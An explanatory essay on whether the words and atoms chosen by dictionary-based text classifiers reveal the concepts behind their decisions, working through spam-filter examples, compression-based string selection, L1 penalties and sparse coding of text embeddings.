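# Interpreting dictionary-based text classifiers: do the selected words reveal the concepts behind a decision?

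## What it means to read a classifier through its dictionary

Text classification sorts texts into categories, or classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which convert a text into long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. A dictionary-based classifier instead describes each text with a few entries from a fixed inventory and uses that description to choose the class. People can read the entries, and developers often present them as the concepts behind the decision. In *Lightweight Conceptual Dictionary Learning for Text Classification Using Information Compression*, for instance, Wan, Alpcan and colleagues (2024) wanted a classifier with "conceptual words in the decision-making process". The strings their program picked out as typical of spam text messages include some that seem relevant to spam, such as "FREE" and "claim!", and others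 that don't, such as "to" and "our".

### From a message to a score

A *dictionary* is an inventory of *atoms*. An atom can be a word, a phrase, a string of characters or a direction in a vector space, which is a particular pattern across the numbers a model uses to represent a text. Each atom has an *activation* for every text, which measures how strongly the atom is present. A word atom's activation is usually 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. A text's activations together form its *code*, which is *sparse* when nearly all of them are zero.

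Suppose a small spam filter has six atoms and receives the message "Free prize! Call now to claim." (Message, atoms and numbers are all invented.) The filter is a *linear classifier*. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number, the atom's *weight*, and adds the products to a constant:

score = constant + (weight₁ × activation₁) + … + (weight₆ × activation₆)

A score above zero means spam. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until most of the labeled examples score on the correct side of zero.

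| Atom | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| free | 1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| call | 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| now | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| home | 0 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| lor | 0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |

The contributions come to 3.8. The constant is −2.0, so the score is 1.8 and the message goes to the spam folder. "Prize" and "to" have no atom in this dictionary and leave no trace in the code. ("Lor" is a particle of informal Singapore English. It matters further down.)

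### Four kinds of dictionary

People wrote the first dictionaries by hand. The General Inquirer, a program that Stone and associates developed in the early 1960s for content analysis (the systematic coding of what texts contain), looked up each word of a text in lists that researchers had drawn up. In one of its dictionaries, "money" indicates a concern with "wealth", and so do "resource", "industry" and "economy" (Evans, *Computer Environments for Content Analysis*). A hand-written dictionary like this is called a *lexicon*, and researchers name its categories before the program processes any text.

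A program can also select strings from the training texts. Wan and colleagues did this with a method from file compression. For their spam task, they kept 23 of 62,236 candidate strings and classified 98.02% of the test messages correctly. An atom of this kind needs no separate label, at least to identify it as a string of characters.

Other dictionaries consist of learned directions, an idea that comes from signal processing. Engineers wanted to write a signal, such as a sound, as the sum of a few standard waveforms. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the signal, D holds the waveforms, called atoms, and z is the sparse code that weights them. Finding the best such sum is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, therefore used a greedy method called matching pursuit, which takes the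 waveform that best matches the signal, subtracts it, and repeats with what remains. Around the same time, other researchers began to learn D from data instead of fixing it in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, that atoms learned from natural images resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

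The same equation applies to language. The signal h is now a text embedding (a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, with similar meanings close together) or the internal activations of a language model. A common tool for learning the dictionary is a small network called a sparse autoencoder. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a classifier of news topics. It has 6,144 atoms, of which 8 are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The atoms have no names, so someone has to read the passages in which an atom is active and work out what they have in common. The news classifier also differs from the spam filter in that it computes its decision from its original activations, not from the atoms. The researchers added the dictionary afterwards to describe those activations.

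The most recent kind of atom is a written definition, which a language model applies to each text. In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026), one model compares texts from opposite classes and proposes definitions, such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative". The method then tests whether other models agree when they apply each definition independently.

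Wang and colleagues sort text representations by whether the entries have names and whether the classes guided their construction. Keyword lists have named entries but are built without using the classes, while directions fitted to the classes predict well but are unnamed. Definitions like theirs have both properties, but their method was less accurate than a sparse linear classifier on unnamed embedding dimensions. Across ten tasks, their method's mean balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) was 0.708, against 0.790 for the linear classifier.

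### What counts as a concept

Authors in this field use the word "concept" loosely. *Concept Decompositions for Large Sparse Text Data Using Clustering* (Dhillon and Modha, 2001) defines a "concept vector" as the average of the word counts in a cluster of similar documents, rescaled to length one. This definition does not require anyone to recognise what the cluster is about. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and state that it need not have a natural human description. A network may well rely on regularities that people have no word for.

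That definition is reasonable for studying networks, but it is too broad for the claim that a person can read a decision off its atoms. For that claim, a concept has to be something a person could recognise in new texts from a description. "Offers something at no cost" qualifies, since a stranger could go through a hundred unseen messages and mark the ones that fit.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) formalizes the link between description and examples. It uses a function β that maps statements to the objects that satisfy them, and a function γ that maps objects to the statements that are true of them. A set of statements T and a set of objects M form a concept when each set determines the other, so that M = β(T) and T = γ(M).

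The definition shows precisely where the trouble with word atoms lies. Let M be all messages in which the atom "free" is active. Every message in M contains the word "free", and every message that contains the word is in M, so "contains the word 'free'" is a perfect name for the atom, though not a very informative one. "Offers something at no cost" fails as a name because some messages in M offer nothing, and plenty of messages outside it offer something free in other words. Readers can easily miss the step from the string to the meaning, because the same word is used for both.

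### Four claims in one sentence

"These atoms are the concepts behind the decision" sounds like one statement. It contains at least four:

- The classifier uses the atom.
- The atom's name says when the atom is active.
- The named concept, and not something correlated with it, links the atom to the class.
- A reader who sees the atom draws the right conclusion about the classifier.

Other researchers have made similar distinctions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a question such as "Is this the honesty feature?" doesn't specify what is being investigated, and that without a specified target, even a careful measurement can validate structure no more meaningful than a random baseline. Barez and colleagues propose measuring separately whether an explanation matches the effects of interventions, whether the components it names cause the behaviour,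 and whether it helps people. They want authors to report all three results, not just the favourable ones. The spam filter is small enough to show why a single measurement is inadequate.

An atom can be active and correctly named without being used in the decision. In the invented message, the word "now" is present and its atom is active, but the atom's weight is zero, so the score is 1.8 with or without it. A display that lists the active atoms would still show "now" next to "claim". Even an atom that changes the score may not change the outcome. Removing "free" lowers the score to 0.6 and the message is still spam, while removing "claim" lowers it to −0.2 and the message gets through.

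In a linear classifier, each atom's contribution equals the change in the score from removing it, so it is simple to check how the classifier uses the atom. Wan and colleagues trained either a linear classifier or a network with one hidden layer, whichever did better. In the network, an atom has no single weight, and its effect can depend on which other atoms are active. Methods exist for dividing such a model's prediction among its inputs, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most of them compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, not the effect of changing an input. For the news classifier of Kerrigan and colleagues, such attributions are even further from an atom's effect, because the atoms are not the classifier's inputs.

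**Name.** Suppose the filter's developer displays the atom "free" as "free offer". That name fits the invented message, but it doesn't fit this legitimate one from Hugging Face's *sms spam collection*, a copy of a public set of real text messages: "I am waiting machan. Call me once you free." The atoms "free" and "call" are both active, and "free" still adds 1.2 to the score, so the classifier does use the atom, but the name is wrong. The total is −0.2, the same as for the prize message without "claim", and the filter correctly lets the message through. Measuring accuracy would therefore not expose the wrong name.

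Lexicons have a similar weakness. In LIWC, a program that counts words in hand-built categories, an asterisk stands for any ending. Its 1999 manual notes that the entry "plum*", which one might file under fruit, will also count "plumbing" and "plump". With learned directions, people have to guess at the name from the start, and sometimes they cannot find a good one. When five doctoral students used Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, some found atoms that they could not interpret, or whose behaviour they could not reproduce with their own test sentences.

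**Link to the class.** The atom "lor" has a weight of −1.5, so it counts strongly against spam. The name "the informal particle 'lor'" is accurate because the atom is active exactly when the particle occurs. A natural explanation of the weight is that informal messages come from friends rather than advertisers.

The origin of the messages suggests another explanation. According to UCI's *SMS Spam Collection* (2012), the data repository's page for the public set, 3,375 of the 4,827 legitimate messages came from a corpus collected at the National University of Singapore, largely from Singaporeans and mostly from students. Of the 747 spam messages, 425 came from a British web forum. A filter trained on this collection could give "lor" a negative weight simply because the particle marks messages from Singapore, the source of most of the legitimate ones. The arithmetic and the name would be the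 same under both explanations. The difference would show on new data, where a spammer in Singapore who writes the way people there write would have the message's spam score lowered by 1.5. Such an atom is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the class in one dataset without being what the class means.

A reader can misinterpret the selected words even if the filter uses the atom "claim", the atom is active in messages that invite the recipient to claim something, and such invitations really are a mark of spam. Someone who sees "claim, free, call" as the reasons for the decision may conclude that the filter detects fraudulent prizes, and so expect it to stop "You have won a holiday! Ring us today." None of the six atoms is active in that message, so the filter lets it through with a score equal to the constant, −2.0, which is lower than the score of the note from the waiting friend. Another reader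 might assume that the sender could have got past the filter by leaving out "free", but the score without it is still 0.6, which is high enough for the message to be blocked.

Both mistakes concern what the filter will do next, which one can measure. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the probability that people predict a model's behaviour correctly with the explanation, minus the same probability without it. A list of true and well-named atoms can have zero utility, or negative utility if it makes people confident in the wrong prediction.

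An atom can satisfy all four claims and still explain very little. Wang and colleagues examined an earlier method, the Text Bottleneck Model, in which a single language model both proposes the concepts and applies them. On the task of recognising sports news, one of its two concepts was "mention of athlete or sports team". This concept alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.972, compared with 0.980 for both together. It is clearly a concept, and the classifier depends on it, but it nearly restates the class, so a reader learns little from it about how the classifier recognises sports news. Wang and colleagues therefore add the requirement that an atom should carry information distinct from the class it helps to predict.

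## Selecting words and phrases from the training texts

Whether someone can read a classifier's atoms as concepts depends partly on how the atoms were selected. The system of Wan and colleagues is a useful example because its steps are simple enough to do by hand. It collects repeated strings from the training texts, ranks them by how unevenly they are spread over the classes, describes every text with the top-ranked strings, and trains an ordinary classifier on those descriptions.

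### Collecting repeated strings

The first step comes from Lempel-Ziv-Welch (LZW), a compression method from 1984. LZW builds a dictionary of the strings it has already processed and shrinks the file by replacing repeats of those strings with short codes. Wan and colleagues use only the dictionary.

The scan starts with all single characters as atoms. At each step the program finds the longest atom that matches the text at the current position, adds that atom plus the next character as a new atom, and continues from that next character. On the phrase "call call call call", with _ for a space, it goes like this:

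| Step | Longest match | Next character | New atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a | ca |
| 2 | a | l | al |
| 3 | l | l | ll |
| 4 | l | _ | l_ |
| 5 | _ | c | _c |
| 6 | ca | l | cal |
| 7 | ll | _ | ll_ |
| 8 | _c | a | _ca |
| 9 | al | l | all |
| 10 | l_ | c | l_c |
| 11 | cal | l | call |

The word "call" enters only on its fourth repetition, after ten fragments. In a large collection, all the common words eventually enter, along with a great many fragments, so a few thousand text messages can produce 62,236 candidates.

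A second version of the program works with whole words. Given the messages "call now to claim" and "call now to win", it adds "call now", "now to", "to claim", "claim call", "call now to" and "to win" to the dictionary. The phrase "claim call" is in neither message, but it arises because the program joins all the training messages into one long string before the scan. Wan and colleagues keep such atoms, partly because they expect the next step to remove them. Joining the messages also makes the dictionary depend on their order. The researchers ran the procedure ten times with the order shuffled and found no significant difference in results, but they don't report whether each run produced the same atoms.

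Up to this point, the method has not used the classes. An earlier system did not use them at all. Paskov, West and colleagues (2013), in *Compressive Feature Learning*, chose the set of word phrases that gave the most compact encoding from which a program could reconstruct the texts exactly. Both methods favour strings that repeat, and strings repeat for many reasons. Spam messages, for example, can be near copies of each other. Waheeb and Ghazali (2017), in *Content-based SMS Classification*, pooled the SMS collection that Wan and colleagues used with two others. Removing exact duplicates left 1,482 spam messages, and they then discarded 247 of these as near duplicates that differed only in digits or currency symbols. A stock phrase from one advertiser's template can therefore occur many times.

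### Scoring the strings

To choose among the candidates, Wan and colleagues give each atom a score for what they call discriminative power:

score = n × (log₂ M − H)

Here n is the number of training texts that contain the atom, and M is the number of classes. H is the entropy of the atom's spread over the classes, H = −Σ pₘ log₂ pₘ, where pₘ is the share of those n texts that belong to class m. Entropy is zero if all n texts belong to one class and reaches its maximum, log₂ M, if they are spread evenly. The bracket therefore measures how far the spread is from even.

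Their example has six texts, two in each of three classes. One atom occurs in both texts of the first class and in one text of each of the others. Its shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so H is 1.5. Since log₂ 3 is 1.585, its score is 4 × (1.585 − 1.5), or 0.34. Another atom occurs only in the two texts of the first class, so its entropy is zero and its score is 2 × 1.585, or 3.17. Wan and colleagues print scores of 2 and 4, which are the values for four classes, where log₂ M is 2. With this error, the second atom still scores higher, but by a factor of two instead of about nine.

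The factor n gives common words a large advantage. With two classes, a word that occurs in 1,000 texts, 600 of one class and 400 of the other, scores about 29, while a word that occurs in 20 texts, all of one class, scores 20. This preference may be sensible for accuracy, since the rarer word can help with only a few texts, but it is a bad sign for someone who hopes to read the dictionary as a list of what is distinctive about each class.

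Unequal class sizes cause a worse problem. In the SMS data, 86.6% of the messages are legitimate and 13.4% are spam, according to the collection's description, *SMS Spam Collection v.1*. A word unrelated to the class will appear in legitimate and spam messages in about that proportion. The score measures how far this split is from an even one, so the word gets about 0.43 for every message that contains it. A word scores zero only if it occurs in equally many messages of both classes, which here means it is about six and a half times as likely to appear in a spam message as in a legitimate one.

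Standard measures avoid this by taking the class sizes into account. The best known is chi-squared, which Waheeb and Ghazali compute from four counts: a is the number of spam messages with the word, b the number of spam messages without it, and c and d are the same two counts for legitimate messages. With N for the total,

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Waheeb and Ghazali leave out the N, which does not change the ranking. The value is zero when the word and the class are independent. The table below shows both measures for four invented words, using the real class sizes.

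| Invented word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Score of Wan and colleagues | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a third of each class | 249 | 1,609 | 802 | 0 |
| In all spam and nothing else | 747 | 0 | 747 | 5,574 |
| Equal counts in both classes | 200 | 200 | 0 | 497 |
| In a few spam messages only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 130 |

The score of Wan and colleagues ranks the word that carries no information about the class above the one that identifies spam perfectly. This is easy to fix by measuring the distance from the actual class shares instead of from an even spread. The four words then score 0, 2,166, 221 and 58, which puts them in the same order as chi-squared does.

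Information gain may be a better choice than chi-squared. It measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the class. Waheeb and Ghazali compared these two measures and the Gini index on their pooled messages, using the same type of classifier with ten dictionary sizes, and information gain did best at every size. All three measures, like the score of Wan and colleagues, are calculated for each word separately.

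### The atoms for spam

Wan and colleagues give examples of high-scoring atoms. For legitimate messages these are "I", "go", "so", "my", "do", "at", "it", "here" and "thing". For spam they are the digits 0 to 9, "ur", "to", "our", "call", "your", "mobile", "FREE" and "claim!". The list has 18 entries if the digits count as one and 27 if they count separately, so it can't be exactly the 23-atom dictionary that produced the reported accuracy.

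The atoms for legitimate messages are short, very common strings, as expected from the arithmetic above. Because 87% of the messages in the collection are legitimate, a string can score high just by being common. These atoms may still be informative, since people probably write "I" and "my" more often to a friend than in an advertisement. But the scores would be much the same if people didn't, so an atom's place on this list doesn't show that it is typical of legitimate messages.

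Lists from the character version of the program, such as the 23-atom dictionary, are also harder to interpret because the score counts every message that contains the string, even inside a longer word. "Thing" covers "something", "anything" and "nothing". "Ur", which looks like texting shorthand for "your", also covers "your", "our", "hour" and "sure".

Other evidence supports some of the spam atoms. In *$100,000 Prize Jackpot. Call Now!*, Tan, Goharian and Sherr (2012) ranked features of the same collection by mutual information (also called information gain). The presence of a number ranked first, and "claim" was one of the words they found only in spam. "FREE" is a better sign of spam because Wan and colleagues kept capital letters, so it doesn't match a friend's message such as "call me once you free".

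"To" is harder to explain. If most of its occurrences were in spam, fewer than 747 of the 4,827 legitimate messages (about 15%) could contain it, which is implausible for such a common string. More likely, it scored well because it is frequent, and Wan and colleagues then assigned it to spam for some other reason. They don't explain how they divided the atoms between the two columns.

One candidate is message length. *Detection and Prevention of Smishing Attacks* (2025) reports that 362 fraudulent messages, picked by hand from the spam in this collection, average 24.72 words, against 14.76 for legitimate messages. Suppose "to" makes up 2% of the words in both kinds of message. If words occurred independently and every message had the average length, "to" would appear in about 39% of the fraudulent messages and 26% of the legitimate ones. An atom like this could help a classifier just because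 fraudulent messages are longer, even if both groups use the word at the same rate.

### Coding a text by its nearest atoms

Once it has its dictionary, the program converts each text into a code of ones and zeros. A few short strings can't spell out a whole message, so it doesn't insist on exact matches. It compares each atom with the same number of characters at the start of the text and works out the share of positions at which they differ. The atom with the smallest share gets an activation of 1, and if there is a tie the longest atom wins. The program then cuts off the stretch of text that the atom covered and repeats the comparison on the rest. (The published pseudocode cuts the text by the distance instead of the atom's length. An exact match has distance zero, so the program would never get past one. This is presumably a misprint.)

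Wan and colleagues set no limit on how bad the best match may be. The table shows what happens to the invented message "ball game tonight" if the dictionary consists of the spam-task atoms listed above:

| Text still to code | Nearest atom | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| ball game tonight | call | 1 of 4 |
| _game tonight | claim! | 5 of 6 |
| tonight | to | 0 of 2 |
| night | thing | 5 of 5 |

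The method selects "claim!" in the second round because its third character is "a", as in "_game_", and no other atom matches the text at any position. In the last round no atom matches at any position, so they all tie and the method selects the longest one that fits, "thing". The message ends up with three atoms from the spam column, although it contains neither "call" nor "claim!".

The opposite error is also possible. With the same dictionary, "the call" is represented by the atoms "to" and "mobile", while the atom "call" stays at zero even though the message contains that word. "To" is the nearest match for "th", and "mobile" then covers "e call" because both contain an "l".

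This means that a string atom can't safely be named "contains this string", the one name that seemed beyond dispute. Wan and colleagues also choose atoms by one rule and activate them by another. The score used to choose "call" counts the texts that contain it, but the atom is activated for texts in which "call" was the nearest match. This need not reduce accuracy, because the classifier learns its weights from the activations, including the mistaken ones. But a person who reads "call" in a code may be wrong to assume that the message contains the word. Wan and colleagues don't report how often inexact matches occur. Inexact matches must be common, because there are only 23 short atoms and the messages average about 75 characters or more.

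### From codes to accuracy

The last step is to train the classifier, which is either linear (a support vector machine) or a small neural network. Only the linear one would give each atom a single weight, and Wan and colleagues don't say which they used for spam. A linear classifier with 23 atoms needs 24 parameters, a weight for each atom and a constant. They list about 70,000 parameters for the method in their comparison of model sizes, so either the classifier was a network or the figure includes something other than the classifier.

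They tested the method on six datasets and compared it with nine others, mostly neural networks. Accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset | Word version | Character version | Plain support vector machine | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 97.96 | 98.02 | 98.79 | 98.79 |
| Fake and real news | 98.92 | 98.76 | 94.92 | 97.89 |
| Tweets about Apple | 83.48 | 81.24 | 77.38 | 93.42 |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 81.52 | 83.57 | 79.94 | 90.68 |
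| News topics (AG News) | 56.41 | 54.21 | 85.68 | 92.53 |
| Film reviews | 43.61 | 29.41 | 68.93 | 82.13 |

An accuracy of 98.02% with 23 atoms is impressive, but a filter that calls every message legitimate would already be right about 87% of the time. The test set was a fifth of the collection, about 1,115 messages, so the method made around 22 errors and the plain support vector machine around 13.

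The method falls far behind on AG News, where the texts are longer and the vocabulary richer. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the scan, because texts with little repetition produce a huge number of atoms that each occur rarely. If the film reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, of roughly equal size, both versions did worse on them than random guessing, a result the researchers don't comment on.

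*Text Ranking and Classification using Data Compression* (2021) offers a reason why the results vary so much. It compared compression-based features with simpler ones and found that different methods worked best on different datasets. Explicit counting beat both compression and trained embeddings on some datasets, and a quick analysis suggested that a small set of words was enough to identify each class in those datasets. SMS spam seems to be a similar case. If so, the high accuracy is mostly due to the messages themselves, and many different short lists of strings might have achieved it.

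### Letting the classifier choose its own words

Another way of selecting words is to make selection part of training. In regression with an L1 penalty, the program looks for the weights that minimize

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

where w₁ to wₚ are the weights of all the candidate words and λ is a number that the researcher sets. Every bit of weight now has a cost, so a word keeps a weight only if it improves the predictions by more than that. Most weights end up at exactly zero, and the words that remain are the dictionary. A larger λ leaves fewer of them. The version with squared error is called the Lasso.

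An L1 penalty helps interpretation because the selected words are by construction the ones that the classifier uses. Wan and colleagues instead select the atoms first and train the classifier afterwards, so an atom can have a high score but get a weight of zero or close to it. The program with the L1 penalty also evaluates the words jointly, so there is no reason for it to keep a common word unrelated to the class. The drawback is that it may drop a good word in favour of a correlated one.

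*Concise comparative summaries (CCS) of large text corpora with a human experiment* (Jia, Miratrix and colleagues, 2014) used the technique to summarize how the *New York Times* covered different subjects. For each country, a program marked the articles that mentioned it at least twice, then selected the phrases that best predicted the mark. For Mexico in 2009, the Lasso selected "swine", "outbreak", "drug cartels" and "president felipe", among others. Readers who remember that year's news will recognize the swine flu epidemic, the drug war and President Felipe Calderón.

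Not every phrase is so easy to interpret. The Mexico list also includes "denise grady", the name of a *Times* health reporter. The list for Germany has "group of mostly", and the one for Iraq has "war and who". These phrases presumably helped predict which articles were about the country. An L1 penalty selects phrases that are useful for prediction, whether or not they mean anything to a reader.

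Jia and colleagues therefore had people read samples of the original articles and judge the summaries that different methods had produced, essentially for relevance and clarity. The methods included the Lasso, L1-penalized logistic regression and two simpler ones that rank phrases by their correlation or co-occurrence with the subject. The Lasso was the most robust when the researchers first rescaled the phrase counts to adjust for how often each phrase appears. This rescaling works in the opposite direction to the factor n in Wan and colleagues' score.

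*Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora* (2015) later extended this approach to phrases of any length. The paper describes the resulting summaries as suggestive and leaves researchers to substantiate the suggestions through further investigation.

### The claim of conceptual depth

Wan and colleagues write that each atom's "conceptual depth", by which they mean its discriminative capacity, interpretability to humans and semantic relationships, "provides profound insights into the learning system's decision-making processes". They measured only the first of these, with a score that ranks a useless common word above a perfect marker of spam. They didn't ask readers what the atoms meant to them or test whether atoms with similar meanings behave alike. Their evidence for the other two components is the list of examples, where a reader will notice "FREE"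 and "claim!" more readily than "at" and "it". They acknowledge that the many word fragments in the character version make interpretation harder.

Accuracy figures don't show whether the selected atoms are meaningful, since a classifier can do well without meaningful atoms. Tan and colleagues tested the same type of classifier with different sets of features on the SMS data and measured F1, a score that combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that gets flagged. F1 was 93.6 with whole words and 96.0 with three-character sequences, most of which mean nothing on their own.

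Tan and colleagues also wrote some features by hand to capture ideas about spam. One, called "offer", looked for an invitation to call or visit a website together with a mention of a reward or a rate. It is probably the closest of their features to a concept in the ordinary sense, but it reached only 58.1. The comparison is uneven, because "offer" is a single feature and there are thousands of character sequences. When "offer" was active it was fairly reliable, but it missed a lot of spam, and they thought a fuller list of words would help. Still, a developer who selected features by accuracy alone would have kept the three-character sequences and dropped "offer".

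## Rewriting text embeddings as short lists of atoms

A classifier built on strings treats "free" and "at no cost" as unrelated. Text embeddings place the two phrases close together, so a classifier trained on one can recognise the other. But people can't read an embedding. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *SPINE* with word2vec embeddings, which give each word 300 numbers. They found the positions where "mathematics" has its most extreme values, then listed the words with the most extreme values at each position. One list was "leukemia", "enterprises", "wingspan", "info" and "booker".

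A single position in a text embedding means little because the model spreads each aspect of meaning over many positions. To make the embedding h readable, researchers approximate it as a weighted sum of a few atoms, using the signal-processing equation h ≈ Dz, where D contains the atoms and z their weights. They can then use the code z to describe the text to a reader or as the input to a new classifier.

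### The sparse coding objective

Sparse coding looks for the code z that minimizes

‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₚ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the embedding h and the weighted sum of atoms Dz. The second is the L1 penalty again, applied here to the activations in one text's code instead of a classifier's weights. A larger λ gives a shorter code and a worse fit. Some methods limit the number of active atoms instead of using a penalty, and some require every activation to be zero or positive.

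An invented example with two-number embeddings shows what the penalty does. Suppose a text has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the dictionary contains "film" at (1, 0) and "dull" at (0, 1). This embedding is exactly 0.8 "film" plus 0.6 "dull", and the activations add up to 1.40. If the dictionary also contains a third atom, "dreary", at (0.6, 0.8), the same embedding is also exactly 0.35 "film" plus 0.75 "dreary", which adds up to only 1.10. With a small λ, the program returns approximately this second code, and "dull" disappears even though the text and its embedding are the same. The words in the code therefore depend on which words the dictionary contains.

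The code also depends on λ. At λ = 0.4 it is 0.225 "film" plus 0.625 "dreary", but at λ = 1.2 it is 0.36 "dreary" alone, although a reader would presumably want to know that the text is about a film.

Negative activations cause a different problem. Without "film" in the dictionary, the only exact code is 1.33 "dreary" minus 0.47 "dull". A reader could easily take this to mean that the text is dreary but not dull, when the negative term only reduces the second number, which 1.33 "dreary" makes too large. If the program may use only positive activations, the closest code is 0.96 "dreary". This is easier to read, but it leaves out a remainder of (0.224, −0.168).

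### Atoms that are words from the start

The simplest way to get named atoms is to use the embeddings of ordinary words. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) starts from a standard set of 300-number word embeddings and uses those of 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives as atoms. It adds 11 atoms for grammar and similar properties, such as the average embedding of all nouns. Every word can then be written as a weighted sum of atoms. The sum for "carbon" includes 0.79 "nitrogen", 0.30 "fossil", 0.13 "wood", 0.07 "greenhouse" and 0.02 "sink".

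Some equations are stranger. The largest term for "Coulson" is 0.85 "hacking", presumably because of the phone-hacking scandal that involved the British newspaper editor Andy Coulson. Word embeddings are learned from the words that appear near each other, so an atom can represent a topic that people mention alongside a word rather than the word's meaning. Templeton allows negative activations, and one of the terms for "autistic" is −0.25 "papal", which is hard to explain.

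To classify film reviews as positive or negative, Templeton added up the codes of all the words in a review and trained a linear classifier on the result. The largest terms are:

log-odds of a positive review = −157 dreadful − 153 horrible + 150 fabulous − 140 dull − 132 dreary − 107 worsen − 105 ridiculous + …

The "dreary" term contributes whenever a word in the review has "dreary" in its code, so it can lower the score of a review that never uses the word "dreary". Since "dull" and "dreary" are both in the dictionary, how the program divides a gloomy word between them depends on details like those in the example above.

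The first term that doesn't obviously fit is the 24th, +74 "shall". The words that activate this atom most are "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", and Templeton suggests that it represents a formal, rather archaic tone that angry internet comments lack. This is plausible, but it means that "shall" was not a good name for the atom. In a second task, sorting questions by the type of answer they expect, the atom "wonder" was the strongest evidence that the answer was not a person. It turned out to represent words such as "how" and "why", but not "who". So even when an atom has a name, someone may need to look up which words activate it.

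The classifiers on these codes were slightly more accurate than those on the original embeddings in three of four cases (in percent):

| Input to the classifier | Average nonzero entries per word | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 300 | 85.35 | 84.2 |
| Codes, weak penalty | 127 | 87.51 | 86.2 |
| Codes, strong penalty | 20 | 86.46 | 84.0 |
| Embeddings rebuilt from the weak-penalty codes | 300 | 85.08 | 81.4 |
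| Embeddings rebuilt from the strong-penalty codes | 300 | 83.00 | 75.8 |

The last two rows show that the codes lose information, because the embeddings rebuilt from them do worse than the originals. The codes probably do better because a linear classifier has about 3,000 weights to adjust with a code, compared with 300 with an embedding. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a code represents its embedding faithfully. Analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to" are a stricter test. The original embeddings lead to the right word for 88% of the items in a standard set, compared with 33% for embeddings rebuilt from the strong-penalty codes. Templeton also warns that sparse coding can give very different codes to similar embeddings.

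Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, applied the same idea to CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. Their dictionary has 15,000 atoms. After removing near duplicates, they used the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of captions. A code usually has 5 to 20 active atoms. For a photo of a knife stabbing an orange with a sad face, the atoms with the largest weights were "vitamin c", "oranges", "fresh orange", "depression" and "unhappy".

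SpLiCE allows no negative activations. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a negative concept usually has no meaning ("day" has an opposite, but "tiger" does not). When they allowed negative activations, the fit improved slightly, but the atoms matched people's captions less well, since many of the negative ones stood for things that weren't in the picture.

Classification with these codes was nearly as accurate as with the original embeddings. On portraits of celebrities, accuracy fell from 98% to 97% for gender and from 91% to 88% for whether the person wears glasses. The codes were much worse at reproducing the embeddings themselves. Measured by the angle between the original and the rebuilt embedding, the fit was often no better than with a dictionary of random directions.

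### Atoms learned first and named afterwards

The alternative is to let a program find the directions that best fit the embeddings, and to interpret them afterwards. A common algorithm for this is K-SVD, which holds the atoms fixed while finding a sparse code for every embedding, then adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. If each code may contain only one atom, the procedure amounts to clustering, so these atoms are closely related to the "concept vectors" of Dhillon and Modha.

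Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used K-SVD on word embeddings to separate the senses of ambiguous words. They showed, under a simplified model of how people produce text, that the embedding of a word such as "tie" is approximately an average of the embeddings its senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs. They learned about 2,000 atoms, which they called "discourse atoms", and allowed at most five per word. One atom for "tie" should then lie close to "shoe" and "jacket", and another close to words about drawn matches.

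A discourse atom is a point in the same space as the words, so people usually interpret it by listing the nearest words. *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths* (2021) used this approach to find the topics in descriptions of violent deaths. The list is evidence for what to name the atom, but someone still has to decide what the words have in common.

Atoms learned from sentences are often harder to interpret. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, learned atoms from image captions and listed the ten captions with the highest activations for three of them. The captions for the first atom all describe something "laying" on something else, such as a cat on a suitcase or a man on a beach. Those for the second are mostly about parked vehicles, but also include food in a bowl on a table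 and a boy on a bench. Those for the third include a herd of goats, people in lounge chairs, several large kites and a banana flower, and the researchers could not tell what the atom represented.

Subramanian and colleagues replaced K-SVD with a sparse autoencoder, which turned each 300-number word embedding into 1,000 activations between 0 and 1, one per atom. Training penalized errors in rebuilding the embedding, a high average activation for any atom, and activations in the middle of the range. The atoms are far easier to read than the original positions. One atom active for "internet" has the top words "wireless", "telephone", "cellular", "cable" and "broadband", and another has "youtube", "myspace", "twitter", "advertising" and "ads".

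On sentiment classification, the new codes did slightly better than one set of original embeddings (72.4% against 71.4%) and slightly worse than another (72.7% against 73.5%). With 2,000 or more atoms, the atoms became easier to interpret, but accuracy on such tasks dropped severely. In the extreme case of one atom per vocabulary word, every atom would have a perfect name, but the codes would no longer capture the similarities between words, which are the reason for using embeddings.

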